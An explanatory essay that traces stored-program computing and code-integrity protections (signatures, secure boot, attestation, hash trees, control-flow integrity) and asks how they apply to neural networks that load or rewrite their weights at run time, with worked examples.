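# Stored Programs and Swappable Neural Weights: Integrity Checks for Networks That Load Their Weights at Run Time

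## What a stored program is, and how weights can be one

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so it can read and overwrite an instruction just as it can a number. Nearly every general-purpose computer since the 1950s has worked this way. Some neural networks similarly fetch their weights, the numbers that determine what they compute, from a memory while they run, and in a few designs the network also rewrites them. In both cases, anything that can write to the memory can change what the machine does. Engineers have spent decades developing ways to protect and check stored code, but it is far from obvious how much of that work applies to weights.

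### Code with an address

*Turing's Zeitgeist* (Carpenter and Doran, 2014), a history of the computer that Alan Turing designed in 1945, explains the basic vocabulary. Memory is divided into small pieces called words, which all hold the same number of binary digits. The words are numbered in order from zero, and a word's number is its address. To work on a word, the processor often copies it into a register, a temporary store of its own.

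An instruction is a pattern of binary digits too. When it is stored in a word of memory, it has an address like everything else there. The machine can fetch it to carry it out or to inspect it, and can also replace it. Whether a word holds an instruction or a number depends on how the machine comes to read it, not on the digits alone.

Earlier machines kept program and data physically apart. ENIAC, an electronic calculator at the University of Pennsylvania, originally had its program in cables and switches that people set by hand. Its writable electronic memory held only 200 decimal digits. J. Presper Eckert, one of its two chief designers, estimated that the cables, switches and built-in tables effectively held another 7,000 or so digits of program and data. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) describes Eckert's argument for moving the program into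 memory as pragmatic. The move would cut the time needed to set up a problem, and the designer would no longer have to guess how much room programs and data would each need. Although it mattered little at the time, the move also meant that a program, which on ENIAC only a person could rewire, could now change as a result of the machine's own calculations.

The phrase "stored program" came later. Haigh and colleagues trace it to an IBM team in Poughkeepsie in 1949, whose experimental computer had a plug board for up to 60 instructions as well as an electronic memory and a magnetic drum. The team needed a name for the program that was not on the plug board.

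### The marker digit in the First Draft

The *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, which circulated in 1945 under the name of the mathematician John von Neumann, spread the stored-program arrangement. EDVAC was to be ENIAC's successor. *Von Neumann's First Computer Program* (Knuth, 1970) describes its planned memory as 8,192 words of 32 binary digits each, divided into 256 "tanks" of 32 words. Picking a tank took eight binary digits and picking a word within it took another five, so an address was 13 digits long.

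Von Neumann did not make the words in memory fully interchangeable, though he found it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". The first digit of every word marked it as a number (0) or an order (1), his term for an instruction. Godfrey and Hendry (1993), in *The Computer as von Neumann Planned It*, translate the design into modern terms and classify this as tagged memory. If the machine came to a word marked 0 while working through its orders, it loaded the number into the arithmetic unit and moved on, rather than trying to obey it. If an order wrote a number into a word marked 1, the write replaced only the 13 digits of the address and left the rest of the word unchanged, a rule given in the closing sentence of the First Draft.

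An example shows why anyone would want to write to an order at all. Suppose a program has to add up 100 numbers, which sit at addresses 500 to 599. The planned EDVAC had no means of expressing "the next item in the table", so the order that fetches a number has to contain a different address on each pass. In simplified form (the real machine would have needed several orders for some of these lines), the program might look like this:

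| Address | Marker | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Fetch the number at address 500 |
| 11 | 1 | Add it to the running total |
| 12 | 1 | Add 1 to the counter in word 20 |
| 13 | 1 | Write the counter into word 10 |
| 14 | 1 | Pick 10 if the counter is below 600, otherwise 16, and write the choice into word 15 |
| 15 | 1 | Jump to address 10 |
| 16 | 1 | Go on with the rest of the program |
| 20 | 0 | 500 |

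On the first pass, word 10 fetches the number at address 500. The counter goes up to 501, and the order in word 13 writes 501 into word 10. Since word 10 has the marker 1, only its address digits change, so "fetch the number at address 500" becomes "fetch the number at address 501". The jump in word 15 gets its address the same way. The planned EDVAC had no order for jumping on a condition, so a program had to use the sign of a number to select one of two addresses, then store that address in the jump order that followed.

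By the time the sum is complete, this program has written to its own orders 200 times. Word 10 now refers to address 600 and word 15 to address 16, so the program in memory differs from the one the operator loaded and must be reset before it can run again. But word 10 is still a fetch and word 15 is still a jump, because the program could not change 19 of the 32 digits in each order.

Haigh and colleagues conclude that von Neumann deliberately eliminated the possibility of a program overwriting itself, and that unrestricted code modification was therefore not part of the stored-program idea in its first influential statement. This needs some qualification, because the loop above does overwrite part of itself. The rule prevented a program from converting one operation into another, such as a subtraction into a jump, but still allowed it to change addresses. A program that alters where a jump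 leads can make the machine carry out existing orders in a sequence nobody planned, without changing any operation codes. The rule therefore limited what a stray or malicious write could do, but did not make the program's behaviour fixed.

If ordinary writes cannot create an order, orders must get into memory some other way, and Godfrey and Hendry point out that the First Draft does not explain how. They presume that the input and output equipment would have handled this. If so, the protection had an exception for input, and whoever controlled the input equipment controlled the program.

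### How programs stopped rewriting themselves

Von Neumann's group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton soon dropped the restriction in their next design, as did the designers of other machines modelled on EDVAC. *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, 1946) still distinguished two kinds of write. A "total substitution" replaced everything in a word, while a "partial substitution" replaced only the address inside an order. The paper justified partial substitution by the need for interpolation, which estimates a value that falls between the entries of a table. Which entries the program needs depends on a quantity the machine has just calculated, so the result of one calculation has to be used to change the orders for the next. But a program could now use either kind of write, with no marker to restrict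 it to partial substitution.

Some of the pioneers saw a program's ability to change its own instructions as an advantage. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two chief designers, told a Harvard symposium in 1947 that machines of the EDVAC type had three fundamental characteristics that affected how people would prepare problems for them. One was the ability to store instructions alongside numbers and modify them using other instructions. He argued that long calculations mostly consist of short sequences repeated with small variations. Memory was too small to hold every variation, and a machine that could produce the variations itself would save the operator the work. The earliest surviving program for a stored-program computer, a sorting routine that von Neumann wrote in 1945 to test his instruction set, modifies its own instructions to reach data at a calculated address.

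Such tricks became less necessary within a few years because designers added two pieces of hardware. The first was the conditional jump, which early stored-program computers always had. This instruction continues from a different address if, say, a certain number is negative, so the program in the example no longer needs to write to word 15. The second was the index register, which was working at the University of Manchester by 1949 and which other designers widely copied. With an index register, the order in word 10 can read "fetch the number at address 500 plus whatever the index register holds". The register counts from 0 to 99 while the order stays the same. According to Haigh and colleagues, these features made programs smaller, faster, and easier to write and debug. They do not discuss security, but the change affected that too, because somebody can compare a program with the original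 at any moment if its instructions stay the same while it runs.

ENIAC is good evidence that useful programs do not have to rewrite their own code. In early 1948 a team working with von Neumann converted it to the new style of programming, with the instructions in read-only memory. It then ran a complex program with conditional branches, reads from calculated addresses, and a subroutine called from more than one place. It did this before June of that year, when the Manchester "Baby" ran what is usually credited as the first stored program. The converted ENIAC does not qualify under the stricter definition, which requires writable memory. Programmers have for decades regarded self-modifying code as bad practice, and most high-level languages offer no way to write it.

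Systems software, such as loaders and operating systems, must be able to write code into memory. A program has to be in memory before it can run, and another program, called a loader, usually puts it there. The loader treats the incoming instructions as data, reading them from a card, a disk or a network and writing them into memory, where the machine then executes them. An operating system does the same whenever it starts an application or replaces one piece of code in memory with another. Haigh and colleagues describe this kind of software as the niche in which code modification finally settled.

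Turing had described the process in a talk to the London Mathematical Society, the *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, which Copeland (2004) includes in *The Essential Turing*. Turing's machine, the Automatic Computing Engine or ACE, would start with no instructions in it. The first few punched cards were therefore always the same, and they set up just enough instructions for the machine to read the rest of the pack. Turing expected that operators would then usually have the machine stop, partly to check that the contents of memory were correct. He also wanted programs to test, as they ran, identities that ought to hold if all was well, and to halt and show which test had failed if one did. He meant these checks to catch faults and mistakes, not intruders, though he did worry about people losing track of what they had put into the machine, and thought it would take "efficient librarian types"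 to keep order.

In the same lecture, Turing took self-modification well beyond loops and table look-ups. One technique he recommended was to construct an instruction and then obey it. At a fork in the program, the machine could compute a quantity that was 1 or 0 depending on how far a calculation had got. Adding that quantity to an instruction could make the instruction do something completely different. Turing then imagined a machine whose initial instruction tables could modify themselves if good reason arose. After a while the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition" while the machine still did worthwhile calculations, perhaps the ones its makers had wanted, but more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more by his own work, and felt obliged to regard such a machine as showing intelligence. He said that letting a machine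 alter its instructions provided a mechanism for learning from experience, but that this by itself "does not get us very far".

The machine Turing pictured would be hard to check because its makers had not foreseen its progress when they put in the original instructions. Comparing the tables in memory with the tables on the cards would show only that they differ, which everyone expected. A checker would have to judge the machine by its results instead.

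### Weights as a program

A neural network computes by multiplying and adding. A simple unit takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies each by a weight, adds a third number b, and outputs 1 if the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and b = −1.5, the unit outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If b is −0.5 instead, it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, so it computes "or". The unit follows the same procedure in both cases, and only the value of b differs. Numbers like w₁, w₂ and b are the network's weights (b is often called a bias, but it counts as a weight here), and a large network has billions of them. A training procedure adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors on examples.

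Weights can be a program in this sense. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) write that a network's weight matrix, the table that holds its weights, "is its program". They take the idea from a 1990 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the 2022 paper. They note that in most networks this program becomes permanent once training ends, but their own network keeps modifying its weight matrix with every input it receives.

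Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Neural Stored-program Memory*, extend the comparison to the layout of the machine. They start from networks with an external memory, in which a controller, itself a neural network, determines at each step what to read from the memory, what to write to it and what to output. In earlier systems of this type, the memory held only data, and the controller used one set of weights for the whole run. Le and colleagues object that this departs from the stored-program principle, and they make the objection precise by comparing these networks to a Turing machine, the abstract computer that Turing defined in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a table of rules that gives, for each combination of internal state and symbol on the tape, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The table is the machine's program, and the controller's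 weights have roughly the same function. Turing also showed that one universal machine can do the work of any other if the other machine's table is written on its tape. The neural equivalent is to put the controller's weights into a memory that the network can query. The controller can then load different weights at different steps, and each new set in effect makes it a different machine.

The early computing arrangements have fairly close counterparts among neural networks. An ordinary trained network resembles ENIAC after its conversion, because it reads its program from memory and never writes to it. A controller that fetches its weights from a program store is more like a computer with a loader, except that it can load weights at every step of the computation. The network that Irie and colleagues built is close to Turing's self-modifying instruction tables.

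Weights differ from conventional programs in several ways, some of which matter for security. An order in the First Draft contained a marker, an operation code, and an address. Von Neumann could protect the operation while letting the address change because they occupied different digits. A weight matrix has no such division, since every entry affects what the network computes and no subset of the digits holds only an address, so there is no obvious counterpart to the 13-digit rule. A conventional computer also uses an address to reach exactly one slot of memory, whereas the controller in *Neurocoder* (2020), another network with a program memory, can combine several slots at once in varying proportions. Finally, a processor that meets a meaningless instruction will often stop, which draws attention to the fault, but a network will produce some output from almost any table of numbers of the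 right size.

A conventional processor treats a neural network's weights as data rather than code. Its instructions for multiplying and adding stay the same whichever weights it uses. Modern systems protect instructions with measures such as signed loading and the rule that a page of memory may be writable or executable but not both at once. These protections do not automatically extend to the weights, which determine the network's behaviour.

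### Changes and permissions

Suppose a file holds the three weights of the "and" unit, and someone changes the −1.5 to −0.5. The file stays the same length and still loads without an error. The unit still gives the right answer for two of the four possible inputs, so a quick trial could easily miss the change.

A hash can reveal whether a file has changed. It is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from the file, and for practical purposes it changes if any bit of the file changes. Someone who recorded the original file's hash can compute the hash again later and compare the two. This checks the file's integrity, which means that nobody has changed it without authorisation.

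However, if an attacker can replace both the file and its recorded hash, the new file will pass the comparison. A signature deals with this case. It is a value made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who approved a given hash. A valid signature is evidence of authenticity, the property of coming from the stated source. But a signature does not expire just because its maker has since found a flaw and issued a corrected version, so an attacker can put the old file back with its old signature, and both will pass. The old file lacks freshness, the property of being the current version rather than an earlier valid one.

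A hash of words 10 to 16 taken before the summing loop's first pass would not match one taken after its last, even though there was no attack and the program did exactly what its author intended. A hash detects any change, but integrity depends on whether the change was permitted. For a program that never rewrites itself, such as an ordinary network after training, every change is unauthorised, so detecting change is enough. It is not enough for a network that swaps its working weights as it runs, mixes several stored sets into a new one, or adjusts its weights in response to its input. Some of these changes are legitimate and others may not be, and a hash of the original file does not distinguish them. An integrity check for such a network therefore needs a rule for who or what may change the weights, and a way to detect changes made by anyone or anything else.

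## How computers protect code they are able to rewrite

Conventional computers face this problem with their own code. They must be able to write code to install programs, but an unexpected write to code is usually a mistake or an attack. Some protections prevent the write, while others inspect code as it arrives or look for changes afterwards. What each protection misses depends on when it acts and what reference it uses.

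### Keeping writes away from code

The simplest protection is to keep code where ordinary writes cannot reach it. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical calculator of the 1940s, read its instructions from punched paper tape and kept its data in counters, so no calculation could alter an instruction. Many microcontrollers, the small computers inside appliances and other devices, still keep instructions in one memory and data in another. Each memory has its own address 100, and an ordinary write to that address changes only the data.

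This arrangement needs no reference value because it compares nothing. Its weakness is the exception for updates. Most of these machines have a special operation that writes to instruction memory so that owners can fix the software, and anyone who can trigger it can bypass the separation. The marker digit in the First Draft had a similar exception for input.

General-purpose computers keep code and data in one memory and separate them with permissions. The operating system divides memory into pages of a few thousand bytes and records whether a program may read, write to or execute each one. The processor checks these permissions at every access. Under the write-or-execute rule, a page may be writable or executable but not both at once. Apple's *Protecting code compiled just in time* describes how the memory hardware enforces this rule on the pages a browser uses for generated code.

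The write-or-execute rule blocks a common attack. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more input than it has reserved space for, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. If the input contains machine instructions, the attacker then only has to make the processor jump to them. Under the rule, the processor will not execute them, because the page that received the input is writable.

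However, the processor checks only the page's permission, not its contents. If the page already held the wrong code when it became executable, the rule protects that code. Permissions also have to be changeable, because a loader must write a program to a page before the processor can execute it. An attacker who can write code to a page and then get the operating system to make the page executable can run that code without breaking the rule.

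### Checking code as it loads

Signatures let a computer check that the contents of a file have not changed since its publisher signed it. In Windows, according to Microsoft's security documentation, the publisher signs a hash of the file and puts the signature in the file or in a separate catalogue. Before a file runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows hashes it again, compares the result with the signed hash, and checks that the signature comes from an accepted publisher. Some configurations apply these checks to every program on the machine.

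The signature check is itself code, so an attacker who replaces it can make any file pass. Secure boot addresses this by starting the checks as early as possible. When a Windows PC starts, it first verifies the signature on its firmware, the software built into the machine. The firmware then checks the boot loader, the boot loader checks the kernel, and the kernel checks the drivers and other start-up files. Each check happens before the code runs, and the machine will not load a file that fails.

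Someone still has to decide which signatures to accept. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes a hierarchy of keys. The platform key is at the top and usually belongs to the hardware manufacturer. Anyone who holds one of the key enrolment keys below it can edit two lists in the firmware, one that determines which boot software is allowed and one that determines which is revoked.

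The revocation list blocks signed files that later turn out to be flawed, but each machine has to receive the updated list. Microsoft's original certificates for this system date from 2011 and expired between June and October 2026. Machines that have not received the 2023 replacements still start and run normally, but they cannot receive further updates to either list. If researchers discover a dangerous flaw in a signed boot loader in 2027, these machines will continue to accept that boot loader.

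A signature check covers only the moment of loading. Something may change the code in memory between the check and the end of its run, an interval called the check-to-use gap. A valid signature also does not show that the code is sound, since a publisher can sign a program that has a serious bug.

### Reporting what a machine has loaded

Measured boot uses the same hashes differently, as a record. Most modern PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with registers that software cannot simply set to a value of its choice. As each piece of start-up code loads, the machine adds its hash to a register by a rule that *Windows Measured Boot*, a guide for administrators, gives as:

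new value = hash(old value ‖ new measurement)

The sign ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. Each new value is computed from the old one, so the final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Malicious code cannot erase its own entry afterwards, because it would have to find an input that returns the register to a clean value, and a good hash function makes that practically impossible. Measured boot leaves evidence of the malicious code but does not stop it from running.

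Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code and data a machine has loaded, lets someone elsewhere use that evidence. In the Windows version, a remote service requests the register values and the log of start-up events once the machine is running. The service uses the TPM's keys to verify that the values come from a genuine TPM, then checks whether the machine is in an acceptable state. If it is not, an employer can refuse it access to company files. The service holds the reference values, so an attacker who controls only the machine cannot reach them.

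This kind of attestation can show that the machine loaded the right kernel, but not that the kernel in memory has stayed the same since then.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) apply attestation to a single program. The processor loads the program into a protected part of memory, called an enclave, and computes a hash of it during loading. The enclave can then prove to a remote party that it has this hash and is running on a genuine Intel processor. If the remote party accepts the proof, it might send the enclave a password or a key. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, explains why attestation would be worthless if the memory were not protected after loading. An attacker could load a forged enclave, record its memory contents, then load the legitimate enclave and copy the recording over it. The processor would still report the legitimate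 enclave's identity while running the forged one.

### Detecting changes in memory with a hash tree

Main memory is outside the processor chip, so a person with access to the machine may be able to change it without going through the processor. The chip could store a single hash of main memory, but the processor would then have to reread all of memory for every check. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this by hashing blocks of memory separately and then hashing those hashes together until only one, the root, remains.

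Suppose four blocks contain the numbers 12, 41, 8 and 33. As a toy example, the hash of a block containing the number n is the last two digits of 7n + 1. A left hash L and a right hash R combine into the last two digits of 3L + 7R. It is easy to find a different block with the same toy hash, but a real hash function, used in the same place in the tree, makes this practically impossible.

| Value | Original | After block 3 changes from 8 to 9 |
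|---|---|---|
| Hash of block 1 | 85 | 85 |
| Hash of block 2 | 88 | 88 |
| Hash of block 3 | 57 | 64 |
| Hash of block 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Blocks 1 and 2 combined | 71 | 71 |
| Blocks 3 and 4 combined | 95 | 16 |
| Root | 78 | 25 |

The processor keeps only the root, 78, on the chip and everything else in ordinary memory. To read block 3, it fetches the block's value, 8, and computes its hash, 57. It then fetches the hash of block 4, which is 32, and combines the two to get 95. Finally, it fetches the other pair's combined hash, 71, and combines it with 95 to get 78, which matches the root on the chip. The check used two stored hashes and didn't read any other blocks. For about a million blocks, it would use 20 stored hashes.

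Suppose an attacker changes the 8 to a 9. The same steps now give 64, 16 and a root of 25, which does not match the 78 on the chip. The attacker can also overwrite the stored hashes with 64 and 16, but cannot change the root on the chip.

The tree also detects a replay, in which an attacker puts back old valid data. Suppose this time that the processor itself writes the 9, recomputes the path and stores 25 as the new root. An attacker who recorded the earlier contents of memory then restores the 8, the 57 and the 95. These values are consistent with one another, but they lead to a root of 78, and the chip now holds 25.

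A replay can do damage without changing any instructions. *Caches and Merkle Trees for Efficient Memory Authentication* (Gassend, Suh and colleagues, 2002) describes a loop that sends out a protected program's data, one item at a time, until a counter reaches a limit. An attacker records the counter's value in memory and restores it after each pass, so the loop never reaches its limit and goes on to send out data that the programmer meant to keep secret. The example targets XOM, an earlier secure processor design that attached a hash to each piece of data but could not detect whether the data was current.

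A hash tree takes up memory and slows programs down. If each node has four children, hashes take up a quarter of memory. In simulations by Gassend and colleagues, a simple version slowed programs by up to a factor of ten, because each read from memory meant fetching a whole path of hashes. Their improved version kept parts of the tree in a cache on the chip, where an attacker could not change them. The processor could then stop checking as soon as it reached a cached hash, and the slowdown fell below 25% for most test programs.

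Intel's first version of SGX used a tree of counters. Each block of data has a counter that changes with every write, and a tag, a short code that the processor computes from the block, its counter and a secret key. If an old block is put back with its old tag, the tag does not match the current counter. The tree therefore only has to protect the counters, which take less space than the data. According to Gueron, 4 kilobytes on the chip were enough to protect 96 megabytes of memory. In a test that ran a Go-playing program on ten inputs, the average slowdown was 5.5%.

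Before each write, the processor must verify the old values on the path. Otherwise an attacker could put back an old counter for a neighbouring block just before the write, and the processor would compute a valid tag covering both that old counter and the new one. If any comparison fails, the memory controller locks and the machine has to restart with new keys. An attacker therefore gets one guess per restart, with a 1 in 2⁵⁶ chance of success. Gueron estimates that a successful forgery would take about two million years on a customised machine.

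Both designs check data against what the processor last wrote, not against a publisher's signed hash. If a buggy program overwrites its own data, the processor updates the hash tree to match. The tree therefore detects changes made from outside the chip but not faulty writes made by the processor itself.

Intel later dropped the tree on its servers. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, explain that cloud customers wanted to run whole applications inside enclaves, which needed far more protected memory. Adding a level to the tree would protect eight times as much memory, but each level takes up memory and adds traffic. Intel replaced the tree with encryption alone, which raised the limit to 512 gigabytes per processor, according to an Intel support note. The servers lost protection against a physical attacker who changes or replays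 memory. Intel (2026) offers an optional mode that adds a short integrity code for each small block, but lists no protection against physical replay in either mode.

Johnson and colleagues relied on other measures against attacks by software. In one of these, trusted firmware checks at start-up that no two protected addresses lead to the same place in memory. In October 2025, researchers presented Battering RAM, a small device that sits between the processor and the memory. They explained that "with just a flip of a switch" the device later begins to redirect protected addresses, which allows replay (The Hacker News, 2025). The start-up check gives no protection against this because the memory layout changes after the firmware has checked it.

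Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes a related attack, in which a device passively reads encrypted memory and builds a dictionary for translating it back. SecurityWeek reports that the device costs under $1,000 and quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks attestation for protected execution on graphics processors. Both attacks need physical access, so their importance depends on whether the data's owner trusts the people who run the machine.

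### Programs that write code by design

Some programs write machine code as part of their normal work. For example, a web page may contain scripts in a language that the processor cannot execute directly. A browser can speed them up with a just-in-time compiler, which translates them into machine instructions as the page runs. Nobody can sign the compiler's output in advance, because that output does not exist until someone opens the page.

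Apple's guide to just-in-time compilers shows how an operating system can restrict them. Under a security setting called the Hardened Runtime, macOS normally executes a page of code only if it has a valid signature. A developer who needs an exception must add a special permission that lets the app create a single memory region for generated code. With a further permission, the developer lists the functions that may write to this region. If the app adds functions to the list during startup, it should freeze the list before handling untrusted input.

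To write new code, the app passes one of these functions to a system routine, together with the instructions it wants to store. The routine then takes four steps:

1. It checks that the function is on the list, and the app crashes if it is not.
2. It makes the region writable and not executable for the current thread, meaning the one line of execution that made the request.
3. It runs the function.
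4. It makes the region executable and not writable again.

The switch applies to only one thread, so another thread can execute code from the region while the first can write to it. The write-or-execute rule therefore holds for each thread, but not for the region as a whole.

The function that writes the code must be safe even if an attacker controls its input, so it must validate the instructions before copying them. Apple's sample code names this validation step but leaves the developer to decide what it should check. There is no approved copy to compare the new code with, so the validator has to determine whether the instructions themselves are acceptable. If the compiler produces harmful code by mistake and the validator accepts it, the remaining steps will not catch the error, because they restrict only who can write, where and when.

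According to *Just-In-Time compilation and JIT memory regions*, a set of technical notes, macOS 10.14 and 10.15 on Intel processors allowed generated code in memory that was writable and executable at once. Macs with Apple's own processors do not allow this, so makers of existing compilers had to adapt. OpenJDK, the project behind the main open-source version of Java, opened a task to deal with the new restriction. Mozilla adopted the per-thread switch for Firefox and described it as much more efficient than its previous method, so confining a program that writes its own code does not have to make it impractically slow.

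### Attacks that leave every instruction intact

The protections so far mostly cover the instructions themselves. But a program's behaviour also depends on the order in which the processor executes them, which is often determined by data in writable memory. For example, when a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards. An attacker who overwrites that address can make the processor continue from a different instruction.

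In a code-reuse attack, the attacker redirects a program to code that is already in memory. A well-known version, "jump-to-libc", uses functions from the standard C library, some of which can start other programs. The library has a valid signature and its pages are executable but not writable, so neither a signature check nor the write-or-execute rule stops the attack.

The destination does not have to be an instruction that the programmer wrote. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a five-byte instruction on Intel-type processors, 25 CD 80 00 00 in hexadecimal, which performs a harmless logical operation. If the processor starts at the second byte instead, it reads CD 80, which on Linux is a request to the operating system. The processor makes this request even though the bytes match the signed file exactly.

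Control-flow integrity, the defence that Abadi and colleagues proposed, restricts where a program can jump. Before the program runs, an analysis works out a graph of all the jumps the program may legitimately make, and a tool adds checks to the code that keep execution within the graph. Their main example is a program that uses the same routine to sort one list in ascending order and another in descending order. The program gives the routine the address of a comparison function, either "less than" or "greater than", and the routine jumps to whatever address it receives.

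The tool puts the label 17 at the start of both comparison functions. Just before the jump, it inserts a check that the destination has that label. If an attacker has replaced the address with that of some other library function, the label is missing and the program stops. The tool handles returns the same way. It puts the label 23 at the place in the sorting routine where the comparison functions should return, and 55 at the places where the sorting routine should return.

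The reference here is the graph, and the check happens at every jump whose destination the program computes as it runs. The check can't distinguish between destinations that share a label. The program calls the sorting routine twice, so both return points have the label 55, and an attacker could make the routine return to the wrong one. Abadi and colleagues prevent this with a protected second copy of the return addresses. On their test programs, the basic checks increased running time by 16% on average and by 45% at worst.

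Abadi and colleagues assumed an attacker who can change anything in the program's data memory. Their checks still depend on the write-or-execute rule. An attacker who could overwrite code could remove the checks, and one who could execute data could write new code with the right label. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that self-modifying code and code generated at run time make these conditions harder to meet.

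They also examined several real attacks by hand and concluded that control-flow integrity would have stopped all of them except Nimda and a few similar ones. Nimda, a computer worm, exploited software that misread malformed web addresses and launched a command program. The control-flow graph allowed every jump the software made in doing so.

A data-only attack also stays within the graph. Suppose a program stores a 1 if the current user is an administrator and a 0 otherwise. An attacker who changes the 0 to a 1 gains an administrator's powers, while the program executes its original instructions in an order its author intended. Neither control-flow integrity nor a hash of the code detects this. The replayed loop counter that Gassend and colleagues describe works in much the same way. A hash tree would detect such a change if it came from outside the processor, but not if the attacker made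 it through a bug in the program.

An attack on neural weights usually belongs here, since the processor treats weights as data.

### Five assumptions behind the methods

Abadi and colleagues write that "assumptions are often vulnerabilities" and recommend making them explicit. The protections for conventional code rely on five assumptions, although no single method needs all of them. Neural weights may or may not satisfy these assumptions.

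These checks rely on a known good value. A signature check uses the publisher's hash, an attestation service uses its list of acceptable measurements, and a hash tree uses the root on the chip. Control-flow integrity uses a graph instead of a hash, but the graph must still be produced before the program runs. Just-in-time compilers have no such value for their output, which is why Apple restricts the code that writes it and requires a validator.

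An integrity check works only if what runs is the same as what was checked. It fails whenever something changes between the check and the use, as with Battering RAM. Abadi and colleagues addressed the same problem on a much smaller scale. Their code copies a jump's destination from memory into a register before checking it, then jumps to the address in the register, so an attacker can't redirect the jump by changing the address in memory after the check.

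Most programs do not need to change their instructions once they have loaded, so the write-or-execute rule barely restricts them. A just-in-time compiler can follow the rule too, because translating a script and running the result are separate steps, even if they alternate many times a second. A program that had to change an instruction while executing it could not separate writing from running.

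Authorised changes are rare, and each has an identifiable author. A software company may issue an update every few weeks, which leaves time for someone to test and sign it. If the update proves harmful, the signature shows which key was used to approve it, and the machine's owner can stop accepting that key. Signatures would give much less assurance if the code changed thousands of times a second, because nobody could review the changes and they would have to be signed automatically.

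Finally, a hash can show whether two files are identical to the bit, but not whether a difference between them matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in an error message changes the hash as completely as adding a hidden back door. This is usually acceptable for software, since computers copy files without error and a program with even one wrong bit may fail. The Linux kernel is an exception because it patches its own code in memory as it starts, to suit the processor, so a hash of the running code may not match the hash of the file. A checker then has to work out which patches are legitimate for that processor before it can determine the correct bits.

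## How a neural controller fetches its weights from a store

A neural controller with a program store usually compares a query with a key attached to each stored set of weights, then computes with a mixture of the sets in which the best matches count most. A processor, by contrast, fetches a single stored item.

Le and colleagues added their Neural Stored-program Memory to several existing networks, chiefly the Neural Turing Machine, a 2014 design whose controller has two parts. A state network tracks the computation's progress, and an interface network turns the current state into commands for the data memory, such as which slots to read and what to write. Le and colleagues replaced the interface network's fixed weights with weights that the controller fetches from the stored-program memory at every step.

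### Keys, queries and working weights

Each slot in the program store contains a program and a key. The program is a complete set of weights for the interface network. The key is a much shorter list of numbers, only two in some experiments by Le and colleagues, that the controller uses to find the program. Le and colleagues point out that searching for a program by its content is impractical because a program can contain millions of numbers.

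At each step, the controller produces a query k, which is as long as a key, and a number β, the strength. The first calculation measures how closely the query matches the key kᵢ of each program:

similarityᵢ = (k · kᵢ) / (‖k‖ ‖kᵢ‖)

This is the cosine similarity. If the two lists of numbers are treated as arrows, it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A softmax function then converts the similarities into shares, which are all positive and add up to 1:

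shareᵢ = exp(β × similarityᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × similarityⱼ)

The working weights are the sum of all the programs, each multiplied by its share:

working weights = Σᵢ shareᵢ × programᵢ

Suppose the store holds two programs of two weights each, (1.00, −0.50) and (−0.20, 0.80), and the query's similarities to their keys are 0.9 and 0.1. The result depends on the strength:

| | β = 5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
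| exp(β × 0.9) | 90.02 | 2.46 |
| exp(β × 0.1) | 1.65 | 1.11 |
| Share of the first program | 0.982 | 0.690 |
| Share of the second program | 0.018 | 0.310 |
| Working weights | (0.978, −0.477) | (0.628, −0.097) |

For β = 5, the first working weight is 0.982 × 1.00 + 0.018 × (−0.20), or 0.978, which is close to the first program's weight of 1.00. For β = 1, the result is not close to either program. Neither pair of working weights is in the store, so their hashes will not match the hash of any stored program.

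A higher strength β brings the mixture closer to a single program, but never all the way. Two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so with two programs the smaller share cannot fall below 1/(1 + exp(2β)), which is about 0.00005 for β = 5.

Averaging makes the choice trainable. Training calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error, then adjusts the numbers to reduce it. Under hard selection, a small change in the query usually leaves the choice and the error unchanged, so there is no indication of how to adjust the query. Soft selection avoids this because even a small change in the query slightly alters the shares, and therefore the output.

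The keys need as much protection as the programs. If someone swaps the two keys in the example but leaves the programs unchanged, the shares for β = 5 become 0.018 and 0.982, and the working weights become (−0.178, 0.777). The network then behaves almost as if it had only the second program, and a hash of the programs alone would not detect the swap.

Keys can also cause trouble without any attack. If all the keys point in nearly the same direction, every query matches them about equally well. In the example, the working weights would then always be close to (0.40, 0.15), and having two programs would be pointless. Le and colleagues call this program collapse. To prevent it, they add up the cosine similarities between every pair of keys and include the total as a penalty in training:

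training loss = prediction error + η × Σ similarity(kᵢ, kⱼ), over all pairs of keys

The factor η starts at 0.1 and shrinks during training, so the penalty matters most at the beginning. The penalty acts only on the keys, so two slots with well-separated keys could still learn much the same program.

### One step of the network

The complete network repeats the following steps for each item of its input:

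1. The state network takes the new input, whatever the controller last read from the data memory, and its own previous state. It produces a new state and a list of numbers, c.
2. A small additional network turns c into a query and a strength.
3. The program store returns the working weights for that query.
4. The interface network multiplies c by the working weights, which gives the commands for the data memory.
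5. The controller reads from the data memory or writes to it, as the commands specify.

Some versions have several "heads", each of which accesses the data memory separately. Steps 2 to 5 then happen once for each head, and each head has its own program store.

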